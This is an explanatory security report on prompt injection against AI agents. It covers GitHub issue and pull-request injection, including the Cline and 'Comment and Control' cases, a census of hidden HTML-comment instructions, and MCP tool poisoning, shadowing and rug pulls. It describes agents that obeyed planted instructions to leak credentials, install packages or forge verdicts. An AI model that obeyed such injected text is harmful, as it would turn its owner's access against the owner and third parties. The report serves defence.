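# The context window of an AI agent as a security boundary: what enters it and who can influence it

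## What an agent reads and where trust changes

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it reads text, chooses an action, reads the result and continues until it has an answer. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, gathers the text, carries out the actions and enforces the permissions the agent's owner has set. The context window is everything the harness passes to the model for a single step. Some of that text comes from the owner, but much of the rest comes from strangers, such as whoever wrote a web page or reported a bug, and any of them can write a sentence that looks like an order. If the model acts on that order, which security engineers call prompt injection, it does so with the owner's access.

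### The loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can take hundreds of tool calls, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Text in the third tool result is therefore still in the prompt when the fortieth is added, unless the harness has condensed the conversation by then.

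Bolin uses "context window" to mean the maximum number of tokens (the numbered word fragments a model works on) in one call. The essay *"Disregard that!" attacks* uses the term to mean all of the model's input, including the parts the user never typed, which is the sense that matters for security.

One example is an agent that sorts new issues in a public software project, which are bug reports or requests that people post on the project's page at a code-hosting service such as GitHub. GitHub Next's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) presents a complete agent of this kind. A workflow, which is an automated job that the service runs when some event occurs, starts the agent whenever someone opens or reopens an issue. The agent lists the open issues that have no label, reads their titles and bodies, and looks at the code for background. It then picks one of seven labels, such as "bug" or "question",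 and explains the choice in a comment to the issue's author. Other projects have adopted it, including Apache, whose *Issue Triage Agent* is a copy that runs on a weekday schedule.

On a harness that orders its prompt as Codex does, the triage agent's context would hold these pieces:

| | Piece | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System message | The company that serves the model |
| 2 | Tool descriptions: what each tool does and how to call it | Whoever made the tool; here, GitHub |
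| 3 | Base instructions | The makers of the harness |
| 4 | Description of the sandbox and permissions | The makers of the harness, with the owner's settings |
| 5 | Instruction files in the project, if it has any | Anyone whose change the maintainers have accepted |
| 6 | Working directory and shell | The harness |
| 7 | The task: find unlabelled issues, label them, comment | The maintainers, or GitHub Next if they copied it |
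| 8 | Titles and bodies of the unlabelled issues | Anyone with an account |
| 9 | Code and other issues that the agent looks up | Contributors, and again anyone with an account |

The model's own reasoning and tool calls sit between the results in the last two rows, and they also go back in at the next step. The order varies by product. Real Python, describing coding agents in general, lists instruction files ahead of tool definitions. Whatever the order, the context still mixes text from different authors. Because the task tells the agent to list every open issue without a label, a run triggered by one person's report also reads what other people have posted.

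The harness gives each piece of text a role, a label that ranks its authority, based on the channel it came through rather than who wrote it. Codex gathers "user instructions" from several sources and inserts them under the user role, the same role as the owner's typed request. InfoQ (2026), summarising Bolin's post, lists AGENTS.md, a file of guidance for coding agents, among these sources. Issue text can gain authority in a similar way. GitHub Next provides a variable that lets a workflow paste an issue's title and description into the task, which puts a stranger's words among the maintainers' own instructions. The harness cleans the text first, but GitHub Next still advises workflow authors to treat it as untrusted.

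To judge how dangerous a source is, a defender needs to know who wrote it, when its text enters the context window, whether a person sees the same text that the model receives, and what the agent can do after reading it.

### One sequence of tokens

Before each call, software combines all the pieces listed in the table into one string and converts it into tokens. OpenAI (2025) has published Harmony, the format it uses for its gpt-oss models. In Harmony, a special token opens each message and is followed by the name of the role. A second special token marks where the content begins, and a third closes the message. According to OpenAI, when instructions conflict, the model ranks them by role, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Descriptions of function tools go inside the developer message, so any instructions a tool's author puts there rank above the user's.

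These markers have their own token numbers, and a careful harness can keep a stranger's text from producing one. But the markers don't enforce the ranking. An operating system can keep one program out of another's memory because the processor blocks the access. A language model processes the tokens of an issue and the tokens of the task in the same computation, and it follows the ranking only as far as it has been trained to.

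In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how a model represents role labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to gpt-oss-20b's activations on a short conversation about gardening. Passages written in the style of the model's reasoning scored 85 percent as reasoning under the correct tags, 83 percent with no tags, and 85 percent when the entire conversation was wrapped in user tags.

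Some text, such as an order planted in an issue, sounds like a user's request but arrives as a tool result. In the models that Ye and colleagues compared, the classifier gave such text a less than 20 percent probability of being tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with measured role confusion, from 2 percent in the group with the least to 70 percent in the group with the most.

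The convention does give some protection. In another test by Ye and colleagues, on models from 2025, a fake user command hidden in a web page succeeded in 0 to 2 percent of attempts on every model but one. When they added invented reasoning in the target model's own style, the command succeeded in 56 to 70 percent of attempts. The protection therefore depends on how the injected text is phrased, which would not be true of a partition enforced by hardware.

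### Prompt injection and the SQL comparison

Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3 received a sentence to translate and instead followed an instruction inside it. Goodside typed the text directly into the prompt, and security writers now call this form direct prompt injection.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, someone without access to the system plants instructions in content that the system will retrieve. One of their targets was Bing's chat assistant, which could read the page open in a user's browser. Text hidden from the user on that page changed what the assistant did. Attackers can also plant text in a code repository, send it by email, or persuade a user to paste it in. An issue written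 to steer the triage agent is an indirect injection, even though its author submits it to the project openly. Shutting out untrusted users therefore does not protect an agent that still reads untrusted material. *"Disregard that!" attacks* makes this point at length.

Willison saw a parallel with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is now nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. An insecure program builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command, the quotation mark ends the username early and the database runs the command.

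Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder for the username, and sends the username separately. The database interprets only the query as a command, so nothing in the username can become one. Willison hoped language models could work the same way, with one slot for instructions and another for data. Four days later, Willison published *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, and in April 2023 added that parameterised prompts looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures.

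In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the Centre's technical director for platforms research, explains that a database engine carries out instructions separately from storing data, while a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. A prompt therefore has no equivalent of the placeholder that keeps data separate from instructions in a SQL query. Developers can mark untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate instructions from data. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever completely fix the vulnerability.

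The triage agent is also hard to secure because an issue is supposed to shape what it does, whereas a username should never shape a query. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, makes the general point that agents often should follow instructions they encounter during a task, but developers lack a deterministic rule for when that is safe. Developers would need such a rule even if a model could distinguish instructions from data without error. An issue that contains no instructions, only a false description of a bug, can also lead the agent to apply the wrong label.

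David C proposes a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so its owner has to limit the damage that confusion can cause.

### Two senses of "boundary"

In the strict sense, a security boundary is a line between parties with different rights, where some mechanism enforces a stated policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the usual design, with an untrusted component on one side and the protected resources and a reference monitor on the other. The reference monitor is code that checks every request against the policy and that no request can bypass. The paper puts the model on the untrusted side.

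Zenity, a company that sells security monitoring for agents, has called the context window "the actual security perimeter for AI agents". It argues that the model reads everything in the window as a single sequence of tokens, so if any token can act as an instruction, every source that feeds the window is a way in for attackers. It sensibly advises owners to admit the fewest tokens the task needs and review whatever supplies them, though this advice also suits its products.

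An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly starts from the same fact but gives the opposite advice. It argues that teams that filter for injections are defending the wrong perimeter, because the damage happens when the agent acts. Conventional code outside the model should therefore check each proposed action against a fixed rule before the action runs. If a purchasing agent has a limit of $50,000, the code blocks an invoice for $1.2 million, whatever the agent has read. Comparing an amount with a limit is a closed problem, unlike recognising a disguised instruction, which an attacker can keep rewording.

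Much of this dispute is over the meaning of "trust boundary". Trust does change inside the window, where the maintainers' text stops and a stranger's begins, and UT Austin's lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* use the term for this situation. But nothing inside the window enforces a policy, so an owner who treats it as a firewall is relying on the model's training. In the strict sense, a trust boundary is a place where a policy is enforced, and ordinary software can do that on either side of the model. The harness can keep text out before it reaches the model, and it can block an action after the model outputs a request for it.

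GitHub's *Example: Automated Repository Maintenance* describes two separate controls, integrity filtering and safe outputs. Before the harness assembles the context, integrity filtering removes items whose authors fall below a chosen level of trust. Safe outputs list the changes an agent may make, and the runtime blocks any other change.

The first control can do little for the triage agent, whose job is to read reports from people the project does not know. GitHub Next lists triage among the rare cases in which maintainers might turn off lockdown mode, a setting that keeps out issues from users who cannot change the code. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the second control. The agent has read-only access, and the runtime accepts only comments and the seven labels from it. A stranger who gained full control of the agent's decisions could mislabel issues but could not close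 them or change any code.

The comment is the weak spot. Labels come from a closed list, but a comment is free prose posted publicly on the project's page, and no fixed rule can distinguish a helpful comment from one that a stranger dictated. GitHub's *IssueOps* limits a similar agent to two comments but doesn't restrict their content. O'Reilly concedes that fixed rules protect actions with checkable parameters, while judgments without such parameters need human review and a way to undo the result.

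Controls on an agent's actions also have to cover every route by which data can leave. The sandbox that Bolin describes applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling outside tools, must supply their own safeguards. Even a policy that covers every route can still allow the wrong destination. O'Reilly recounts an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, that the security firm Noma disclosed in September 2025. Noma's researchers planted instructions in the description field of a sales enquiry form. When an employee later asked the agent to process the entry, it sent customer records to an outside domain. That domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations, but its registration had lapsed, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

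## Issue text, pull requests and issue templates

A stranger can often get text into a privileged agent's context just by posting an issue. The post starts a workflow that passes the text to a model, along with the tools and credentials the maintainers have set up for the job. Comments and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) can start workflows in the same way. An attacker who posts an issue also decides when the agent runs, whereas an injection on a web page works only when somebody's agent visits the page.

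Text from issues and pull requests enters the context window either when a placeholder in the workflow file inserts it into the task or when a tool call returns it.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, contrast issues with the README, a project's introductory page. Maintainers write the README and visitors' agents read it, so an attack there needs a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users. Anyone with an account can write an issue, and the maintainers' own agents read it. Those agents often have a shell for running commands, the workflow's secrets, or an access token that can change the repository. (An access token is a password for programs and has nothing to do with the tokens a model reads.)

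### Templates and hidden comments

Many projects give reporters a form to fill in, called an issue template, which maintainers keep as a file in the repository. According to GitHub's *About issue and pull request templates*, contributors who open an issue or pull request automatically see the contents of the matching template in its body. GitHub uses only templates on the default branch, the project's main line of code, so a stranger can change a template only if a maintainer accepts the change.

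Once GitHub has copied a template into an issue, nothing in the text shows which words came from the maintainers. The whole body appears under the reporter's name, and the reporter can edit or delete any of it. A malicious line added to a template would be copied into every later issue that uses the template and attributed to the reporter.

Template authors often put guidance, such as a reminder to list the steps that trigger a bug, inside HTML comments, which browsers don't display. The reporter sees the guidance while typing, but it disappears from the page once the issue is posted. It stays in the raw text, which most agents receive. An attacker can add an HTML comment below a plausible bug report, and a maintainer who reads the issue on GitHub's website will see only the report.

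Maintainers can also use templates to instruct outside contributors' coding agents, which read the template when they fill in a pull request. Nakibly and Babo found that the OpenHands projects use hidden template text to tell agents not to edit a section reserved for humans, so that a person vouches for the testing. Another project, fleetdm/fleet, asks any agent filling in the form to add the names of its tool and model, and the agent did so in the pull request that Nakibly and Babo examined.

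### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers run in their editors or from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude answered and sorted new issues. Adnan Khan (2026) reports in *Clinejection* that the workflow's settings let any GitHub user start Claude by opening an issue, and gave Claude a shell, file editing and web access. The workflow also pasted the issue's title directly into the prompt.

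According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the job's GitHub permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, but not push code. Khan found that the only secret the job could access directly was its Claude API key. However, an attacker could still use the workflow to reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository. The title of the test issue was written to look like an error message and included an instruction to install a helper package. The package's address seemed to belong to Cline's own repository, but it could point to code in an outsider's copy. Installing a package can run a script that comes with it, so Claude had no chance to inspect the code before running it. Claude followed the instruction in every attempt. The title was visible, but no person had to read it before the workflow ran.

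The second step used the build cache, where GitHub workflows keep files such as downloaded libraries to save time on later runs. Any workflow on the default branch can read from and write to the same cache, even if its workflow file doesn't set up caching. Cline's nightly release workflow restored its libraries from this cache. An attacker who controlled the triage job could leave altered libraries there, and the nightly job would run them in the same environment as its publishing credentials.

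GitHub does not let a workflow overwrite a cache entry, but it deletes the least recently used entries when a repository's cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. Since 20 November 2025 it has done this immediately instead of once every 24 hours, so an attacker could fill the cache with junk, wait for GitHub to delete the real entries and save new ones under the same names, all within a single run. The nightly job did not use a language model, so a defender who reviewed only the workflows containing agents would have missed it.

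Using separate credentials for nightly test releases would not have helped much either. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, the two stores for editor extensions, tie an access token to a publisher, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under the same publisher. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, the nightly and production releases of its command-line tool used the same package.

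Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email, and tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February without a substantive reply. Khan published the details on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline removed the workflows. It also began replacing its credentials. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan they held valid Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier token.

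Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Its staff had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

The unauthorised version differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added script, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. It was available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog, reports about 4,000 downloads, though that count does not show how many machines ran the script. Cline found no unauthorised release of its editor extensions. It now tests revoked credentials to confirm that they no longer work, and it publishes to npm without long-lived tokens.

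#### What is known about the thief

Khan showed that the injection worked on a copy of Cline's repository, and described the rest of the chain without running it against Cline. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) includes his later statement that he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository. There is good evidence that someone else did, because between 31 January and 3 February Cline's nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way that matches a known side effect of Cacheract, Khan's public tool for demonstrating cache attacks. Khan called the triage workflow the most obvious way in but could not confirm that the intruder had used it.

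Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, identified a deleted GitHub issue from 28 January as a likely starting point for the intrusion. Bargury recovered it by searching a public archive of GitHub activity with the help of an AI agent. An account called glthub-actions, with a lowercase L in place of the "i" in "github", had opened the issue. Its title asked the targeted agent to install a package with the same name as one Khan had used in tests on 2 January. Khan confirmed that the test repository had been public, so the intruder could have copied the idea before Khan published it. About five minutes after opening the issue, the account closed it and changed the title to "user error".

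Bargury states with high confidence that this account stole the credentials and published version 2.3.0. The theft is plausible, because the issue came three days before the strange failures began, but the account's payload script has disappeared, so nobody can check what it did. The claim that the account published the release is weaker. mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a record of the same investigation, leaves open whether glthub-actions published it or a third party had obtained the stolen tokens. As the security company SafeDep noted in *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026), no one has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen.

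### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published attacks on three vendors' GitHub agents under the name "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that in each attack the agent reads untrusted GitHub text, runs commands, and leaks credentials through GitHub itself, so the attacker needs no server to receive them. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* is the source for the leaked credentials listed below.

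| Agent | Where the text was | What started the agent | What leaked | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Pull request title | Opening the pull request | Anthropic key and GitHub access token | A comment listing them as security "findings" |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Issue title and comments | The workflow, automatically | Gemini key | A public comment on the issue |
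| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | HTML comment in an issue | A person assigning the issue to Copilot | Four credentials, including a GitHub and a Copilot token | A code change the agent pushed |

Only the Copilot attack needed a person's help, and the HTML comment made that help easy to get. A developer could read the issue, find it reasonable and approve it without seeing the hidden comment that Copilot receives.

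GitHub had also built three defences around Copilot, and each had a gap. It removed secrets from the environment of the agent's shell but not from the parent process, where the shell could still find them. Its scanner for leaked secrets did not recognise them once they were altered. Its firewall blocked unknown destinations but allowed connections to GitHub, because the agent has to push code there.

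GitHub now states in its documentation that it filters hidden messages and does not pass text in HTML comments to Copilot's cloud agent. It is unclear whether GitHub added this filter after Guan's report or whether the attack got around it.

All three vendors confirmed the findings. Anthropic paid $100 for them, Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and blocked one command in response. Google added warnings to its agent's prompt. Guan pointed out that neither change removed the broad tools the attacks relied on. Microsoft Threat Intelligence also found that a related Anthropic product, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted content. Cline had used the same action.

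None of the vendors published a security advisory or requested a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Guan objected to this, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, because many projects pin their workflows to a fixed version of an action. Without a CVE, their vulnerability scanners have no entry to match against that version, and the owners may never learn that they are exposed.

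GitHub classed the problem as a known architectural limitation. According to The Next Web, prompt injection fits the existing system badly because it comes from the model's behaviour rather than a specific coding error, and fixes are only partial. The lack of a complete fix is a weak reason to publish no advisory. Anthropic changed its product in response to a flaw it rated critical, and an advisory could have told users about the change and warned them that the risk remained. It would have needed careful wording, because calling a version "patched" could mislead users if an attacker only had to reword the payload.

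### A census of hidden instructions

Khan and Guan showed that such attacks work, but did not show how often people try them. Nakibly and Babo set out to count attacks that put instructions to AI agents in text that GitHub does not display. They collected every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026, about 95 million. They added roughly 48 million issues, pull requests, comments and reviews from a public archive going back to August 2025, for a total of 142.7 million items.

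In a one-month trial of searching for suspicious phrases, 116 of the 123 matches left after initial filtering were false alarms, such as ordinary English or people discussing prompt injection. Nakibly and Babo therefore searched for HTML comments, whatever their wording. After they removed routine markers left by bots, 4.9 million items still contained hidden text. A fast model flagged 34,448 of these as possibly aimed at an AI agent, and a stronger model kept 13,141.

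#### The template check

At this stage the count badly misattributed hidden text, because a single hidden line in a project's pull request template would appear as a separate finding for every pull request in that project, each attributed to the contributor who opened it. To correct this, Nakibly and Babo fetched every template version since August 2025 from each repository with a finding, and compared the templates' HTML comments with the hidden text in the items.

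They ignored differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing. Two passages matched if they were identical, if one contained the other and the shorter was at least half as long, or if their Jaccard similarity was at least 0.85. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two passages share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. They did not simply discard repeated text, because an attacker may also post the same instruction many times.

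The check showed that 7,890 of the 13,141 items, or 60 percent, contained no hidden text except the project's own template. Without the check, the census would have attributed text that GitHub had inserted to thousands of contributors. Nakibly and Babo later found 50 items that the check had missed, in which an outside contributor had posted the project's template text, either alongside other hidden text or from a template the researchers could not match.

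The models that selected the 7,890 items made many mistakes, so the figure is not a count of template instructions to agents. The check also does not show that template text is harmless, because it dropped these items regardless of their content and would have dropped a poisoned template too.

Nakibly and Babo then reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand and kept 2,281, in 435 repositories. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 as attacks, but only 32 of those were. The reviewers found another 11 attacks among items the model had labelled as something milder.

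#### Four uses

| Use | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating the project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent posts a hidden claim so that others leave an issue alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A request that an AI reviewer comment in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 15% | An instruction to add robot emojis to the title |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% | A fake maintenance order to print a secret |

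Nakibly and Babo classified a finding as an attack based on whom it would harm. A maintainer may configure the project's own agent to skip an issue, but an outsider who tells it to skip a security check is attacking it. They excluded harmless, openly declared security tests but counted probes that would have sent real data to an outside collector, so some of the 43 attacks may be the work of researchers.

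Thirty-nine of the attacks were in issues and four were in pull requests. Nineteen were meant to steal secrets, 16 to make the agent do something for the attacker, and eight to forge the agent's verdict. One account filed 11 of the attacks by posting the same bait issue in 11 of its own repositories. The issue required any agent that took on the work to star and follow the account's projects first.

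Nine of the 43 attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, which the attackers must have looked up in the project's workflow files. In July 2026, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project and hid a comment in it addressed to the project's duplicate-finding agent. The attacker invented a "maintenance verification mode" and told the agent to use its shell tool to copy the workflow's access token to a place where a later step might print it.

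A subtler attack targeted a small Discord game bot whose owner has a coding agent build the features that users request. One request for a new command included a hidden instruction to make the command award the requester a million points whenever anyone used it, and to keep this secret during review. The attack used no shell tricks and depended only on the agent treating a user's request as a specification.

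#### Markers that anyone can type

The largest group is messages between a project's own agents. In marcusquinn/aidevops, an agent posts a hidden claim on an issue, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the first claim gets the issue. In another project, a script reads a hidden marker to decide which Copilot agent should receive an issue. Such messages rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests between June and September 2026.

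Project insiders or their bots wrote 97 percent of these markers, but anyone who can comment can type the same text. Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers, in 10 projects, that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check, which an attacker would gain most from forging. They saw no attack that copied a marker in actual use. They also did not inspect the code that reads the markers, so some projects may already check who posted them. For anything that grants permission, they recommend a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label.

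#### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo tested whether the 43 attacks could work by giving each one to five models, which acted as the kind of agent the attack targeted. The models had simulated tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. Each model received each item twice, once as raw text and once with HTML comments removed. A response counted as a success for the attacker only if the model took the planted action with the hidden text present and not without it.

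Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never carried out a planted instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, carried out eight of the 43, or 19 percent. Seven of those eight targeted triage agents. A cheap model is a natural choice for these agents because they run on every new issue. Luna followed half of the instructions to forge a verdict, but only four of the 19 instructions to steal secrets.

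Opus returned no answer to 22 of the 43 raw items and Sonnet to 16. In those cases the attack failed, but the issue also went unsorted, which might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to keep a report out of the queue.

These figures are rough. Nakibly and Babo collected one response per item, so they judged multi-step attacks only by the first step. They also used generic prompts instead of the projects' own. The 11 bait issues make the sample less varied than its size suggests.

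No model followed a planted instruction after the HTML comments were removed. But removing all of them would break the coordination markers and reviewer settings that make up most of the findings, so Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author, as GitHub's integrity filtering does, and removing only hidden content from outsiders.

### What rarity says about risk

The 43 attacks were about one in 3.3 million items. This is good evidence against a mass campaign of hidden comments on GitHub in the months the census fully covered. Attacks also did not clearly increase, with 15 in June 2026 and four in September, while new issues and pull requests rose by 55 percent. A small project that runs no agents is at little risk from this kind of text.

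The figure is close to useless for a project that runs an agent on public issues, because its denominator includes every item collected, whether or not any agent read it. The attackers also chose their targets. Of the 43 attacks, 19 hit repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and Gemini CLI received four between March and August. If each of four independent attempts had the 19 percent chance of success seen with Luna in the replay, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.81⁴, or about 57 percent. This only illustrates how quickly the chance of a successful attack grows over a few attempts, since real attempts differ in skill and real agents differ in their defences.

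The count also leaves out attacks written in visible text. It would have excluded both the issue title Khan tested against Cline's workflow and the pull request title Guan used against Anthropic's reviewer. It has limited coverage of comments and reviews, because the archive that supplied them held only about 2 percent of GitHub's issue volume by August 2026.

The number of attempts also does not indicate how much damage one can do. If Bargury's reconstruction is right, a single issue that kept its malicious title for about five minutes led to an unauthorised release with thousands of downloads. The census did not establish whether any of its 43 attacks succeeded against a live agent. Thirty-four were still online and intact in November 2026, including some in issues that maintainers had closed, which agents can still read when they look through old reports.

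A maintainer would learn more from the rate of attacks among projects that let strangers start their agents, broken down by the tools those agents can use. Calculating that rate requires counting the exposed workflows. Researchers have begun to look for them with taint analysis, which traces untrusted fields through a workflow's code.

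## Tool descriptions

An agent's context window usually contains its tool descriptions before the agent reads an issue or a web page. The tools' developers write these descriptions, and the agent's owner may know nothing about them. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) collected 10,121 servers that offer a total of 90,200 tools through MCP. Whoever controls one of these servers can put text into the context window of every agent that connects to it. In a format such as Harmony, that text has higher priority than the user's request. Planting instructions in tool descriptions is called tool poisoning.

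### From the server to the context window

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's machine or over a network. The client is the part of the harness that communicates with it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification's current revision of 28 July 2026, sets out the exchange:

1. The client sends the server a request named `tools/list`.
2. The server returns a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which defines the parameters the tool accepts. It may also have a display title, icons and annotations, which are short statements about the tool's behaviour.
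3. The client places the names, descriptions and schemas in the context window so that the model can choose among the tools.
4. When the model chooses one, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments.
5. The server runs the tool, and the client passes the result to the model.

The specification's example is a weather tool with one parameter, a location, described as "City name or zip code". The model reads parameter descriptions too, so an attacker can plant instructions in the schema as well as in the tool's main description.

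A client may repeat the first three steps during a task. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers must now state how long a client may treat a tool list as fresh. In the document's example, the list stays fresh for five minutes. An agent that works for an hour could therefore receive several versions of the same description.

### Instructions that work before any call

A poisoned tool description can take effect even if the model never calls that tool, because the model reads every description when choosing which tool to call.

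Invariant Labs, a security company, named and demonstrated tool poisoning in April 2025. One early demonstration used a tool that added two numbers. Its description contained instructions to read private files and pass their contents in an extra parameter, and the agent in the code editor Cursor followed them. Cursor's users could see that the tool existed but not its description.

That attack worked only if the agent called the poisoned tool. In another demonstration, the description told the agent that every message sent with a separate, legitimate email tool must go to the attacker's address. The agent obeyed even when the user had named a different recipient. Security researchers call this interference "shadowing".

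The security firm Trail of Bits published a similar attack, "line jumping", the same month. In the firm's *Jumping the line*, a tool description falsely claimed that the user's operating system needed an extra command before every shell command. That command would have let any account on the machine read and change the user's files. Claude Desktop and the other clients the firm tested followed the instruction when they used other servers' tools.

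Shadowing bypasses both the separation MCP is meant to keep between servers and the approval prompts meant to stop a tool from acting without consent. The model reads the malicious server's instruction and follows it when using another server's tool, so the two servers never make contact. The user sees a request to run a tool they trust and may have no reason to suspect a different one.

Names can also cause interference. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a malicious server called "official-paypal-server" that a model might prefer to PayPal's real one. The specification recommends that each server give its own tools unique names, but two servers can still use the same name. It therefore advises clients that combine several servers to prefix each tool's name, and warns them not to rely on the name a server gives itself.

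### What the user approves

The client can ask users to approve a server and its tools when they connect it, and again before each tool call. The connection prompt is the natural place to show tool descriptions, while the call prompt shows the arguments the model has chosen.

The approval screen for an MCP tool may not show the user all the text that the model receives. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that the approval screen and the model's input come from separate paths through the client's code, and that the protocol does not require them to match. Rashidi tested eight ways of planting text through an MCP server. In all eight, the text reached the point where a client would add it to the context window, and in one, it was invisible on the approval screen.

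Rashidi wrote the test client, including its approval screen, and did not test whether a model would obey the text. The results therefore show what the protocol allows, not how any particular product behaves. Rashidi got the same results with three server libraries, but this adds little evidence about approval screens, which are part of the client.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven MCP clients, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5 except Gemini CLI. Five did not check tool descriptions for suspicious content before passing them to the model. Security outcomes differed even between clients running the same model. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every argument in their tool-call prompts, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values, and in one attack the stolen credentials were out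 of view.

### Changes after approval

In a "rug pull", a server offers a harmless tool, then changes it after users approve it. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes an example from Invariant Labs in which a server offered a tool that gave a fact of the day, then added instructions to send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker's phone number.

*ETDI* (2025), a proposal for preventing such changes, explains that clients miss them because they often record an approval by the tool's name or version. If the server changes only the description or schema, the client doesn't ask for approval again.

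MCP has a message for announcing that a tool list has changed, but Rashidi notes that it is meant to make the client refresh its copy, not ask the user for approval again. A malicious server can also choose not to send the message and wait for the client's copy to expire.

Servers that run on the user's own machine can also change if their installation instructions configure the client to fetch the latest package at every launch. Zhao and colleagues point out that a user could inspect the code, approve it and run different code the next day.

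The current specification leaves most of these decisions to clients. In its terms, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The page on tools asks the following of them:

| Subject | What the client has to do |
|---|---|
| Annotations | Must treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted |
| Available tools | Should make clear which tools the model can use |
| Calls | Should show the inputs, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and let a person refuse |
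| Matching names from different servers | Should distinguish them, for example with a prefix |
| Results | Should validate them before passing them to the model |
| Full text of descriptions | No requirement to show it or check it for instructions |
| Changed definitions | No requirement to tell the user or ask for approval again |

The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), states the broader principle that users must explicitly consent to and understand all data access. A client that hides tool descriptions from users or accepts new ones without telling them can hardly meet that standard, but the detailed rules don't specify how to meet it.

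### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *MCPTox*, a benchmark based on 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools. They used language models to draft poisoned tools and checked each case by hand, producing 1,348 test cases. In each test, they put the poisoned description in the system prompt beside a real server's tools, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the tool call it made.

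A case counted as a success for the attacker only if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the planted action. The cases followed three patterns:

| Pattern | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| A request for the poisoned tool leads to a different action | The user asks for the time, and the agent reads a private key | 36.7% |
| A request for another tool leads to an extra action | The user asks for a new file, and the agent first reads a private key as a "security check" | 26.7% |
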